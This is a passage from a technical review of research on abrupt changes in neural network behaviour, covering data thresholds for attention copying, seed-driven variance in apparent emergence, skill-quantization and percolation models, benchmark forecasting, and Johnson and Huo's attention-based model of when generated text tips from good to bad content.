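The penalty for copying is $\Delta^2$, and the other term is the gain from fitting the data. A small gap brings almost no gain, because the preceding token is one of 25 and still receives little attention. But softmax exponentiates the scores, so attention rises much faster as the gap widens. The gain can then exceed the penalty at some distance from $a=0$, even though it is smaller than the penalty for small steps away from uniform attention. This produces two separate minima.

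Lavie and colleagues estimate the threshold by finding where the energy is equal at $a=0$ and at a value of $a$ that stays fixed as sequences grow. Their result corresponds to $a=1$. In long sequences, the gap there is close to $\ln\sqrt L$, so the cost is $\tfrac14\ln^2L$. Setting this equal to the gain gives

$$\frac{\ln^2L}{4}=\frac{n}{sL}\,\frac{V-1}{V}\,\frac{1}{2+sLV/n},$$

and solving for $n$ gives

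$$n^*\approx\frac{sL}{4}\,\frac{V}{V-1}\,\ln^2L\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4(V-1)}{\ln^2L}}\right).$$

The required data therefore grow roughly as $L\ln^2L$. For the 25-token task, the estimate is 252 sequences, or about 280 if the two minima are found numerically. Lavie and colleagues report a jump at about 300.

Copying is still imperfect just after the jump. With the same parameter values, the energy formula gives the preceding token about 6 per cent of attention just before the transition, about 19 per cent just after it, and about 36 per cent at 800 sequences. This fits the trained networks, in which the copying pattern began to appear at 300 sequences and was sharper at 800.

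The formulas also show how the thresholds change with sequence length if the vocabulary and $s$ stay fixed:

| Sequence length | Uniform attention, linear | Copying, linear | Copying, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 320 | 250 |
| 100 | 28 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 85,000 | 39,000 |

Lavie and colleagues describe the advantage of softmax as a factor of order $\sqrt{LV}$, which would be about 70 for sequences of 1,000 tokens. Including the logarithms they leave out reduces the factor to about 2.2.

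The derivation is not a complete proof, because it replaces the actual training set with an average over all possible sequences and takes some coefficients of the energy from a numerical fit. Restricting it to two patterns was reasonable, since they accounted for nearly all the attention in networks trained with Adam. All the Adam runs with softmax attention reached the deepest minimum, but some with linear attention got stuck in a shallower one, and Lavie and colleagues left those out of the comparison.

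### Whether the jump comes without warning

Lavie and colleagues conclude that softmax attention gives no precursor signal and that copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities" before the threshold. They expect linear attention to give such a signal because its first transition is second-order.

This conclusion concerns the amount of data, not training time. Within a single run, attention can shift gradually before the loss drops, as Gopalani and Hu found on another task. An ability that appears without a precursor as the dataset grows may therefore still have one during training.

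Even for data, the claim is strictly true only in the limit of long sequences. According to the energy formula for sequences of 25 tokens, the preceding token receives 4.2 per cent of the attention with 100 training sequences, 4.7 per cent with 200 and nearly 6 per cent just before the jump, compared with 4 per cent under uniform attention. This early rise is small and would disappear in very long sequences, but precise measurements could detect it at this length. In their appendix, Lavie and colleagues write more cautiously that the order parameter need not show a smooth precursor.

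The theory also predicts the onset from the sequence length, the vocabulary and the noise. Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model's abilities, so an observer would have to rely on measurements.

### Heads that specialise in stages

When a model has several attention heads, training on more data can also lead them to specialize. Catteau and colleagues use sequences in which one token, at a random position, carries a signal and the rest are noise. The signal is a combination of hidden directions called features. The model must output the token with the signal. Each head has one trainable vector for scoring tokens, and the model averages the heads' outputs. The order parameters are the overlaps of each head with each feature and of the heads with one another.

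In one version, a weak feature always has the same sign, while a strong one is positive in half the sequences and negative in the rest. A head aligned with the strong feature attends to the right token when the sign is positive and away from it when the sign is negative. Two identical heads can therefore use only the weak feature. Once $\alpha$ passes a threshold, the heads align with the strong feature in opposite directions, so each attends to the right token for one of the signs. Their overlaps with the strong feature grow continuously from zero and the error curve has a corner, as in a second-order transition. Training from random weights with $d=2{,}000$ reproduced the predicted overlaps and errors, so these runs did not need to start near the solution.

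Heads can also differ without having learned different features. When the penalty on large weights is small, the two scoring vectors differ over an intermediate range of $\alpha$, but only in directions unrelated to either feature. The heads fit chance patterns in the training set, and their overlaps with the features remain identical. This solution can increase the amount of data the model needs to reach useful specialisation. Different attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that heads have learned different aspects of a task. Replica symmetry is most doubtful when the penalty is small, as Catteau and colleagues acknowledge, although simulations with $d=6{,}000$ agreed with the prediction.

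The model learns features of different strength at different thresholds in the amount of training data. One example has four heads and two features that vary randomly around zero, with variances 5 and 4. With little data, the model finds neither feature, and its test error at first rises with more data because it fits noise. It then picks up the stronger feature, and with still more data the weaker one. Yüksel and colleagues observed similar staged learning during training, but here the order comes from the global minimum of the loss at each amount of data.

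Catteau and colleagues repeated Yüksel and colleagues' experiment with training sets of fixed size to see whether the stages also depend on the amount of data. As the dataset grew, the fully trained transformers used more groups of earlier positions. In this task, the model predicts the next token in sequences whose tokens depend on one another, so staged specialisation does not require independent Gaussian tokens. How much data each stage requires still depends on the model. For the original Gaussian task, Catteau and colleagues calculated that the best possible statistical method could detect the features with less data than attention requires.

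### When data and training time give the same threshold

For the first specialisation, Catteau and colleagues connect the threshold in data to a time in training. Let $m$ be the overlap that is about to grow. Near $m=0$, the loss averaged over all possible data falls by $\tfrac C2m^2$, where $C$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the dataset and the penalty $\lambda$ on large weights are both large, the part of the training loss that depends on $m$ is

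$$\tfrac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2$$

per dimension. Zero overlap stops being a minimum at $\alpha=\lambda/C$. In online training, where every step uses new data, the same curvature makes the overlap grow exponentially. If the random starting weights have size $\eta$, it begins near $\eta/\sqrt d$ and takes a time of about

$$\tau\approx\frac1C\ln\frac{\sqrt d}{\eta}$$

to become noticeable.

For one feature with variance $\nu$, $H$ heads and $L$ tokens, expanding the loss gives $C=\nu(L-1)(L-2)/(HL^3)$, and growth is fastest when heads align in opposite directions. Catteau and colleagues tested the connection with $\nu=8$, two heads, five tokens, $d=5{,}000$, $\lambda=3$ and $\eta=0.001$. These values give $C=0.384$, which predicts a data threshold of 7.8 sequences per dimension, or about 39,000 sequences, and a time of about 29 units. In the simulations, the changes occurred close to both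 the predicted amount of data and the predicted time.

The connection explains how a threshold in data can appear as a sudden drop during training. It is exact only for strong penalties and very small starting weights. Even then, the length of the wait before the drop and the amount of data required are not interchangeable, since smaller starting weights increase the first without changing the second. Catteau and colleagues accept that other sudden changes may come entirely from training dynamics, with no threshold in data.

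### BERT models trained on different amounts of text

Catteau and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in language by training small versions of BERT, a model Google introduced in 2018 to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Each has four layers, eight heads per layer, vectors with 512 entries, and roughly 29 million parameters. They adapted a 2024 experiment in which grammatical attention heads formed during a sudden drop in the loss.

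The researchers trained separate models on between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens from books and Wikipedia, with five random seeds for each dataset size. They trained each model for 10,000 steps and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. They used 1,000 annotated newspaper sentences to test whether attention heads link words that are grammatically related. In "the cat sleeps", for example, "the" depends on "cat", so a head succeeds on "the" if its strongest attention link is with "cat". The score is the share of words that the best single head links correctly.

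This score rose steeply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the held-out loss changed abruptly along with it. Results also varied more between seeds near the rise. Keeping the best checkpoint complicates the comparison, because models with little data overfit early and so have earlier best checkpoints. To separate the effects of dataset size and training length, Catteau and colleagues followed models with 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences for 15,000 steps. The grammatical heads formed abruptly, but only when the dataset was large enough, so longer training did not make up for too little text.

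The match between BERT and the solvable model is only qualitative. The theory does not predict how many sequences BERT needs, and no measured property of English text corresponds to the model's hidden features. The critical amount of data also depends on the learning rate when training stops at the best checkpoint, so the data alone do not set the threshold. Catteau and colleagues checked the four most common grammatical relations separately and found that all four emerged at about the same dataset size. They suggest that BERT acquires these relations together, whereas their model recovers features one by one.

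The experiment does not establish a phase transition either, because the researchers trained only one size of BERT and could not test whether the rise becomes sharper in larger models. They propose repeating it across model sizes and with different training procedures that all run to convergence. If those procedures needed the same amount of text, the data would explain the threshold more convincingly than the training procedure would.

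## Abrupt change with model size and the role of chance

In the BERT experiment of Catteau and colleagues, runs with different seeds differed most near the amount of text at which grammatical heads appeared. Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread near the model sizes at which an ability seems to emerge, and they argue that this spread explains much of the apparent jump. Studies of model size usually train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds, varying only the seed.

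### Two clusters of addition models

Their main task was adding long numbers. The models wrote the answer backwards, with extra markers to help them line up the digits. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they needed a rule that works on longer numbers than they had seen. A sum counted as correct only if every token was right.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size in two series. The first series had eight heads per layer and 1 to 12 layers, and the second had six layers and 1 to 12 heads per layer. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that solved most of the 40-digit sums and one that solved few. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in the first series and at two heads per layer in the second, which they interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. The exact minimum depth is uncertain, because their appendix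 also lists two-layer models among those with the clearest split.

A second task, run with 250 seeds per model size, was to count from one number to another. Every one-layer model, whatever its width, was nearly perfect at the training length but failed at twice that length. These tasks therefore have a real size threshold, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. Above the threshold, the share of successful runs rises gradually.

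### How a gradual change looks like a jump

Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 over six model sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 5% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 5% | 40.7% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 5% | 45.8% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 90% | 50.9% |
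| 6 | 0.60 | 90% | 56.0% |

The mean score rises by about five points with each increase in size, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent between the fourth and fifth sizes. A researcher who trained one model of the smallest size and one of the largest would see the smaller fail and the larger succeed 42 per cent of the time, and the reverse 12 per cent of the time.

The addition models behaved similarly. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean accuracy and the share of runs above 20 per cent changed more gradually, except between two and three layers. Some series with one run per size looked emergent, and others looked almost linear. Using the same seed at every size does not remove this variation, because it produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single model cannot show what models of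 its size can do.

Chance can also make larger models look worse. In four-layer counting models, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as width increased. The successful runs improved throughout, and the mean fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

It is less clear why larger models succeed more often. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), an early version of the study, reported that extra depth raises the chance of success, while extra width raises the accuracy of successful runs. Baherwani and colleagues found on artificial tasks that adding attention heads made learning more efficient, but enlarging each head helped little beyond a minimum size. More heads may give a network more chances to find the right attention pattern.

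### Why the clusters survive a continuous score

All-or-nothing scoring can create jumps, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x).$$

Here $X$ is the set of test sums, and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ given all the correct tokens before it. An average over tokens would hide many failures, because most digits in a wrong answer are right. For example, if a model gives 39 digits a probability of 0.99 and one digit a probability of 0.01, its average loss is 0.12, but its worst-token loss is 4.6.

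The two clusters remained. If the models varied gradually, their worst-token losses should fill the range between the clusters. The gap suggests that a network either has or lacks a rule for longer numbers.

Using a continuous score does not prove this by itself, since the score can be steep enough to split one cluster into two. The clusters also appeared when the researchers used the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct token, which makes the evidence stronger. The split was less clear for counting, where the losses of the failed runs varied widely.

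### Reinitialised Qwen2.5 models

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from the 2024 Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output matrix with random ones, then trained the whole model on one of several mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

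| Parameters | MMLU share of the data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | near 0 in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | one cluster near 0, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | over 20% | around or above 25% in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | around or above 25% in all runs |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a score near zero means the model rarely produces a valid answer. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that did not. Some of the successful runs also recovered part of the knowledge, but the models remained below their original scores.

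The loss on MMLU questions also split into clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its distribution had a single peak, whereas the training loss had only one peak. The larger model also formed clusters when the mixture contained less MMLU data, though the appendix gives 20 runs per mixture for that experiment instead of 80.

The larger model was trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for only two, so some of the larger model's consistency may come from longer training rather than its size.

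### Would independent pretraining give the same result?

The 80 versions of each model began with identical weights except in the parts that the researchers replaced. The experiment could therefore understate the effect of chance, because separately pretrained models differ throughout. It could also overstate the effect, because each version had only a short time to relearn something that the original had learned from far more text, and the failed runs might have caught up with more training. The experiment shows that outcomes can split in language models of this size, but it does not measure how often they split in ordinary pretraining.

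Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial English, with 80 seeds for each configuration. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces a question beginning with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one.

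On sentences where the rules give different answers, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, so the larger models applied a rule more consistently but did not all apply the same one. Mean accuracy can also change abruptly. Across different training sets, it jumped from near 0 to 80 per cent once a tenth of the relevant sentences favoured the correct rule.

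For ordinary text, the best evidence comes from the Pythia models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds. The only two outliers among the 50 runs were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. However, all the models performed at chance on four of the eight benchmarks, so those four could not reveal a split between seeds.

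Results on single prompts were different. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten Pythia runs at each of these sizes. Some of the smaller models had not learned to continue a repeated sequence by the end of training, but all ten models with 160 million parameters had, as had all ten with 410 million. Even so, if the true success rate were 75 per cent, ten successes out of ten would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

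The largest models with repeated runs here have 3 billion parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Three runs are too few to detect an occasional failure, and similar averages can hide opposite results on different abilities.

If a model has an independent 0.5 probability of learning each of 1,000 skills, most training runs learn between about 470 and 530 skills. Their average scores are almost the same, yet any two runs differ on about half the skills. The Pythia models show a milder version of this effect. Their average scores were close, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

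### Many jumps behind a smooth loss

Averaging over skills can also explain why the loss falls smoothly with model size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which a model either has or lacks. It learns them in order of how often they are needed, and skill $k$ is useful on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If learning a skill lowers the loss on those tokens from $b$ to $a$, the average loss after $n$ skills is

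$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. The next skill removes only about $\alpha/n$ of the loss that remains above $a$. With $\alpha=0.4$ and 100 skills already learned, that is 0.4 per cent, even if accuracy on the new skill goes from zero to perfect.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the parameter count $N$, and the remaining loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If every skill must occur a fixed number of times in a training set of $D$ examples to be learned, the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

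Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure. It had 500 tasks, some much more common than others, and each task was to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each task had its own rough threshold in network size, amount of data and training time, but the average loss followed a power law.

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of text for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. In the six smaller models, the remaining loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.083, so doubling the parameters reduced it by about 6 per cent. The largest model did not fit this trend. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which they suggest is because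 those tokens depend on several skills.

This explanation is hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation for language models. They had only one run for each model size, so even the sharp drops could be noise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several that the model learned together.

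According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model's exponents accurately predict the effect of more parameters but usually underestimate how fast the loss falls with more training steps. Michaud and colleagues also treat parameters and data as separate limits on the number of skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea to derive a formula in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

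### A threshold derived from the data

Michaud and colleagues assume that skills arrive suddenly. To explain why they might, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues designed a language whose structure they knew completely (*A Percolation Model of Emergence*, 2025). They varied the amount of training data but kept the model size fixed, so their theory does not predict a threshold in model size. It does show how the structure of a task could determine where a jump occurs.

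A grammar first produces a sequence of word types, such as subject, verb and object. Specific words then fill these places, with limits on which words can go together. For example, a man can walk or be tall, but a telephone cannot walk. The standard version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Every property of a class is valid for every entity of that class, but only 15 per cent of these valid pairs can occur in training.

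A transformer with two layers and two heads per layer learned to generate sentences, put scrambled sentences in order and write sentences that contain given words. It received new sentences at every step and learned in this order:

1. It produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps.
2. At around step 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Soon afterwards, it improved at unscrambling and at using the given words.
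3. At around step 10,000, it began to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Performance on the other two tasks then rose again for sentences that contain descriptions.

Learning a general rule of the language therefore improved the model's performance on several narrower tasks, usually after a short delay. In the third stage, the model's accuracy on descriptions reached 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorising the observed pairs would give about 15 per cent, so the model must also have accepted valid pairs that were not in its training data.

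They compare this stage to percolation, in which adding random links between points suddenly joins many small clusters into a large one. Entities and properties are the points, and each observed pair is a link. Suppose the model has seen that a woman eats, that a student eats and that a student jumps. A chain of links then connects "woman" to "jumps", so the model could infer that a woman can jump.

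If each of the $|E||K|$ possible pairs has been observed with probability $p$, a property has links to about $p|E|$ entities, and each of these has links to about $p|K|$ properties. The chain keeps growing if $p^2|E||K|$ is greater than 1, which gives the threshold

$$p_c\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}.$$

This corresponds to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ observed pairs, or about 4,000 in the standard language. Dividing the language into ten equal classes does not change the total. Above the threshold, the largest cluster grows continuously from zero, as in a second-order transition.

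If the number of entities is fixed, the amount of data required should grow with the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the third stage by a factor of about 1.6. The learning curves for descriptions shifted as predicted, and the timing of the first two stages did not change. But the improvement in unscrambling descriptive sentences came later by a factor of about 4.2, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.5 instead of the predicted 0.5. They do not explain the difference.

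The theory also predicts the position of the threshold poorly. By the paper's figures, each training step contains about 32 descriptive sentences, so 4,000 pairs would occur within about 130 steps, long before the third stage. If a pair must occur four times before it counts, as assumed in another of the paper's estimates, the threshold moves to about 7,000 steps. That is much closer to the observed 10,000, but the exponent would rise from 0.5 to about 0.85. The simple percolation model therefore cannot match both the position of the threshold and its shift.

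### Forecasting benchmark scores

Researchers forecast the abilities of large language models by extrapolating from measured scores, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether scores improved predictably as the pretraining loss fell. Only 18 (39 per cent) showed a smooth, predictable trend. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, varied widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

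The trend for the same task could also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved predictably in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they described accuracy $Q$ as a function of training compute $C$:

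$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^\alpha}.$$

$A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the benchmark, and for multiple-choice tests accuracy was first rescaled so that chance performance scores zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. With a hypothetical $\alpha$ of 0.3, two tenfold increases in compute would raise accuracy from 20 to 45 and then to 67 per cent.

The formula, fitted to smaller training runs, predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, though the error reached 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Methods that first predict a loss and then convert it to accuracy had larger errors.

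However, Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, because these varied too much. Their formula can therefore forecast how an ability will improve once it is measurable, but it does not show that the ability's first appearance was predictable. They also kept the training recipe fixed and warn that scores on collections like BIG-Bench, which supplied some of the 46 tasks, can jump suddenly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes forecasts of downstream performance as less reliable than forecasts of loss, but often accurate under controlled conditions.

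Poor tuning can make small models misleading too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random training settings, such as learning rates, on models with 4 million parameters or more. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. With 16 settings per size, they could not find a reliable relationship between size and loss, but with 256 they could. An experimenter who tries only a few settings may therefore underestimate how well small models can perform and overestimate the gain from size.

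The step from loss to abilities relies on earlier evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. The Qwen2.5 experiment may be an exception, since its training losses formed one cluster but its MMLU results formed two. If ordinary pretraining can produce the same pattern, a forecast will need to give both the chance that a run learns the ability and the score the run reaches if it does.

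## Sudden changes within a single generated text

Even with fixed weights, a language model can switch abruptly from one kind of output to another, because each token it generates becomes part of its next input. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, modeled this feedback with a single attention head and derived a formula for the step at which its output switches from good content to bad. The formula is exact for that head, but applying it to a chatbot requires four assumptions: that trained heads behave like the simplified one, that a stack of layers preserves the effect, that one token can represent a whole kind of content, and that random sampling only adds noise.

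### The tipping formula

The head uses identity matrices for queries, keys and values, so each token has one fixed vector. This vector determines how much attention the token receives, what it contributes and how well it scores as the next output. The model has no feed-forward layer, residual connection or positional encoding. The head attends from the last token, computes a weighted average $c$ of all the vectors in the text, and greedily emits the token whose vector has the highest dot product with $c$.

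Let $G$ be a good token and $B$ a bad one. Suppose the prompt consists of other tokens $P_i$ and the head has already emitted $n$ copies of $G$. The last token is then $G$, so

$$c=\frac{1}{Z}\Bigl(\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot G}P_i+n\,e^{G\cdot G}\,G\Bigr),$$

where $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. The head continues with $G$ as long as $c\cdot G$ is larger than $c\cdot B$. Setting the two equal removes $Z$ and gives

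$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot G}\,P_i\cdot(G-B)}{e^{G\cdot G}\,G\cdot(B-G)}.$$

The head emits $n^*$ (rounded up) copies of $G$ and then $B$. The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours $G$, and the denominator measures how far each new $G$ shifts the balance towards $B$. The output is bad from the start if the prompt favours $B$, and it stays good if the prompt favours $G$ but the denominator is negative.

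A delayed switch therefore requires $G\cdot B$ to be larger than $G\cdot G$. This is possible only if the bad token's vector is longer than the good token's, so it cannot happen when all token vectors have the same length.

### A switch after 22 tokens

Take a prompt with one token, $P=(2,1)$, and let $G=(1,0)$ and $B=(1.1,-1)$ be the only possible outputs. The dot products are $P\cdot G=2$, $P\cdot B=1.2$, $G\cdot G=1$ and $G\cdot B=1.1$, so

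$$n^*=\frac{e^{2}\times0.8}{e\times0.1}=8e\approx21.7.$$

The head emits 22 Gs and then B:

| Gs emitted so far | Attention on the prompt | $c\cdot G-c\cdot B$ | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.800 | G |
| 1 | 73% | 0.558 | G |
| 10 | 21% | 0.092 | G |
| 21 | 11.5% | 0.003 | G |
| 22 | 11.0% | −0.001 | B |

As the Gs accumulate, the prompt's share of attention shrinks, and the output switches when that share falls below one ninth. The difference between the two scores shrinks smoothly, and the switch is sudden only because greedy decoding always picks the higher score, although Johnson and Huo describe it as attention spreading so thin that it suddenly snaps. Exact-match scoring can similarly make steady improvement look like a sudden ability.

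After the first B, the last token is B, so the attention weights change. Leaving out the division by $Z$, the advantage of G over B is now

$$0.8\,e^{1.2}-22\times0.1\,e^{1.1}-1.11\,e^{2.21}\approx2.7-6.6-10.1=-14.1.$$

Each further B lowers this by another 10.1, so the head keeps emitting B forever. This result depends on limiting the head to two outputs, G and B. Since $P\cdot P=5$, a head that could also emit P would repeat P from the start and never emit either.

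Johnson and Huo conclude from the formula that being polite to a chatbot hardly affects whether or when it tips. They expect the vectors of words like "please" to be nearly orthogonal to those of substantive content, and a token whose dot products with G and B are both zero adds nothing to the numerator. But a polite word with the vector (0.5, 0.5) would raise $n^*$ in the example to 24.5 and delay the switch by three tokens. The conclusion depends on where polite words lie in a real model's embedding, which Johnson and Huo did not measure.

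Johnson and Huo's *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (August 2025) restates the model in terms of magnetism, with tokens as spins and softmax as a thermal average. In its main example, a one-token prompt leads to three good outputs before the switch. A longer prompt, with that token twice and two orthogonal tokens in between, leads to six, because only the repeated token counts. When the two middle tokens are not orthogonal, the output switches twice, first from neutral content to good and then to bad. Johnson and Huo give politeness as an example of such content, which seems to conflict with their earlier conclusion.

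### Heads with trained weights

George Washington University's press notice, *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), presented the result as explaining when tools like ChatGPT start producing misinformation. Johnson was more cautious when he told the science website FirstPrinciples, "We're not saying this explains everything about these models." He argues that because all these models consist of attention heads, an instability in a single head should matter in every model.

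Separate query, key and value matrices make a trained head more flexible than the simplified one. Given a run of Gs, an induction head will predict another G, which makes the switch less likely.

Positional encoding can also change the outcome. In an earlier paper, *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson (2025) gave a similar head the vocabulary THEY, ARE, GOOD and EVIL and mixed a small amount of positional encoding into the token vectors. The output switched from GOOD to EVIL because the changing positions gradually rotated the boundary between the two words. Under the tipping formula, which ignores position, these vectors could not produce a delayed switch, because GOOD's dot product with itself (0.26) is larger than its dot product with EVIL (0.245).

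In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) ran an independent test on the trained weights of GPT-2 (2019, 124 million parameters). For 20 prompts such as "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", they calculated how strongly each of the 144 attention heads should favour a right answer over a wrong one, and compared this with the whole model's preference. The strongest correlation for any head was about −0.70, so that head tended to push against the answer the model preferred.

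This correlation is weak support for the magnetic analogy, although Bhattacharjee and Lee call their results strong evidence for it. It is the strongest of 144, each based on 20 prompts, and if the heads were unrelated, chance would produce one this strong about one time in ten. On the prompt about cows, disabling this head changed the gap between the two answers only from −0.85 to −0.88, while disabling a control head changed it to −1.72. The calculation also feeds token embeddings directly into every head, including those in later layers, which normally receive the output of earlier layers. Their study tested which answer GPT-2 prefers next, so it does not test the tipping formula itself.

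### Adding layers

Johnson and Huo argue that more layers can amplify the effect. When they passed their example vectors through a simulated ten-layer network, the vectors for the prompt, good and bad tokens moved closer together. Johnson and Huo (2026) then measured real models in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* and found that the gap between the competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the next-to-last.

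Some of this growth may reflect longer vectors. If every vector became 25 times as long without changing direction, all dot products would grow 625-fold. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports growth in Pythia-12B of 327 to 405 times for three contested questions but only 25 times for a question about the capital of France. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although this comparison has only one factual control.

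The measurements also weaken the claim that a single head determines the outcome. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", the gap in the first few layers of Pythia-12B favoured the good answer, and only later layers reversed it. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports that the formula made wrong predictions when applied to first-layer vectors. The paper therefore uses vectors from the next-to-last layer, which have already passed through most of the network.

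Another test put the example vectors through a full transformer block with ten heads, normalisation and a feed-forward layer. All 50 versions switched within 12 steps, 40 of them at step 5, whereas attention alone switched at step 4. Johnson and Huo conclude that the mechanism survives the full architecture. But the attention matrices in this block were those of the simplified model plus a little random noise, so the test covers small departures from the theory but not trained weights.

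In July 2026, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the derivation to any number of layers, with residual connections and one head per layer. For a prompt with one token, the switch comes when the prompt's share of the last position's vector falls to

$$f^*=\frac{G\cdot(B-G)}{(P-G)\cdot(G-B)}.$$

In the worked example this is again one ninth, regardless of the number of layers. The layers change how quickly the share falls. Giving the single head a residual connection adds an extra copy of G, and the switch comes after 10 Gs instead of 22. In their theory, further layers then delay the switch, because each one carries more of the prompt forward. If attention is spread evenly in every layer, the delay grows without limit as layers are added. Thinly spread attention therefore postpones the switch in the many-layer theory, whereas it was presented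 in the original paper as the cause.

Huo and Johnson also tested GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers and with attention alone. Both versions switched to repeating text, as did the full model. Attention is therefore enough to produce a loop, but it may not cause the loops in the full model. GPT-2 was trained with all its parts, so removing some could easily make it repeat itself for reasons that don't apply to the full model.

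They then used 360 prompts to measure how widely each layer of GPT-2 spreads its attention. Their measure is the entropy of the attention weights, scaled so that 0 means all attention on one token and 1 means equal attention to all:

$$S=-\frac{1}{\ln q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}A_k\ln A_k.$$

Here $A_k$ is the attention on token $k$, averaged over the heads of a layer, and $q$ is the number of tokens. In the full model, entropy fell towards the low end with depth, except in the last layer. It fell similarly in the attention-only version, but stayed high when only the feed-forward layers were removed. Similar patterns appeared in Pythia-160M and in larger versions of GPT-2 with up to 48 layers.

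To see which layers mattered, Huo and Johnson made every token in one layer of GPT-2 attend only to itself. This changed the length of the model's repeating cycles least in layers with low attention entropy, and it often reduced the output to one repeated token in layers with high attention entropy. The spread of attention therefore affects how GPT-2 repeats itself. They did not measure whether the content became harmful or false.

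### From tokens to kinds of content

A harmful answer is rarely one token repeated, so the theory needs a vector for each kind of content. Johnson and Huo set G to the average of the next-to-last layer's vectors for six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and B to the same average for six bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat".

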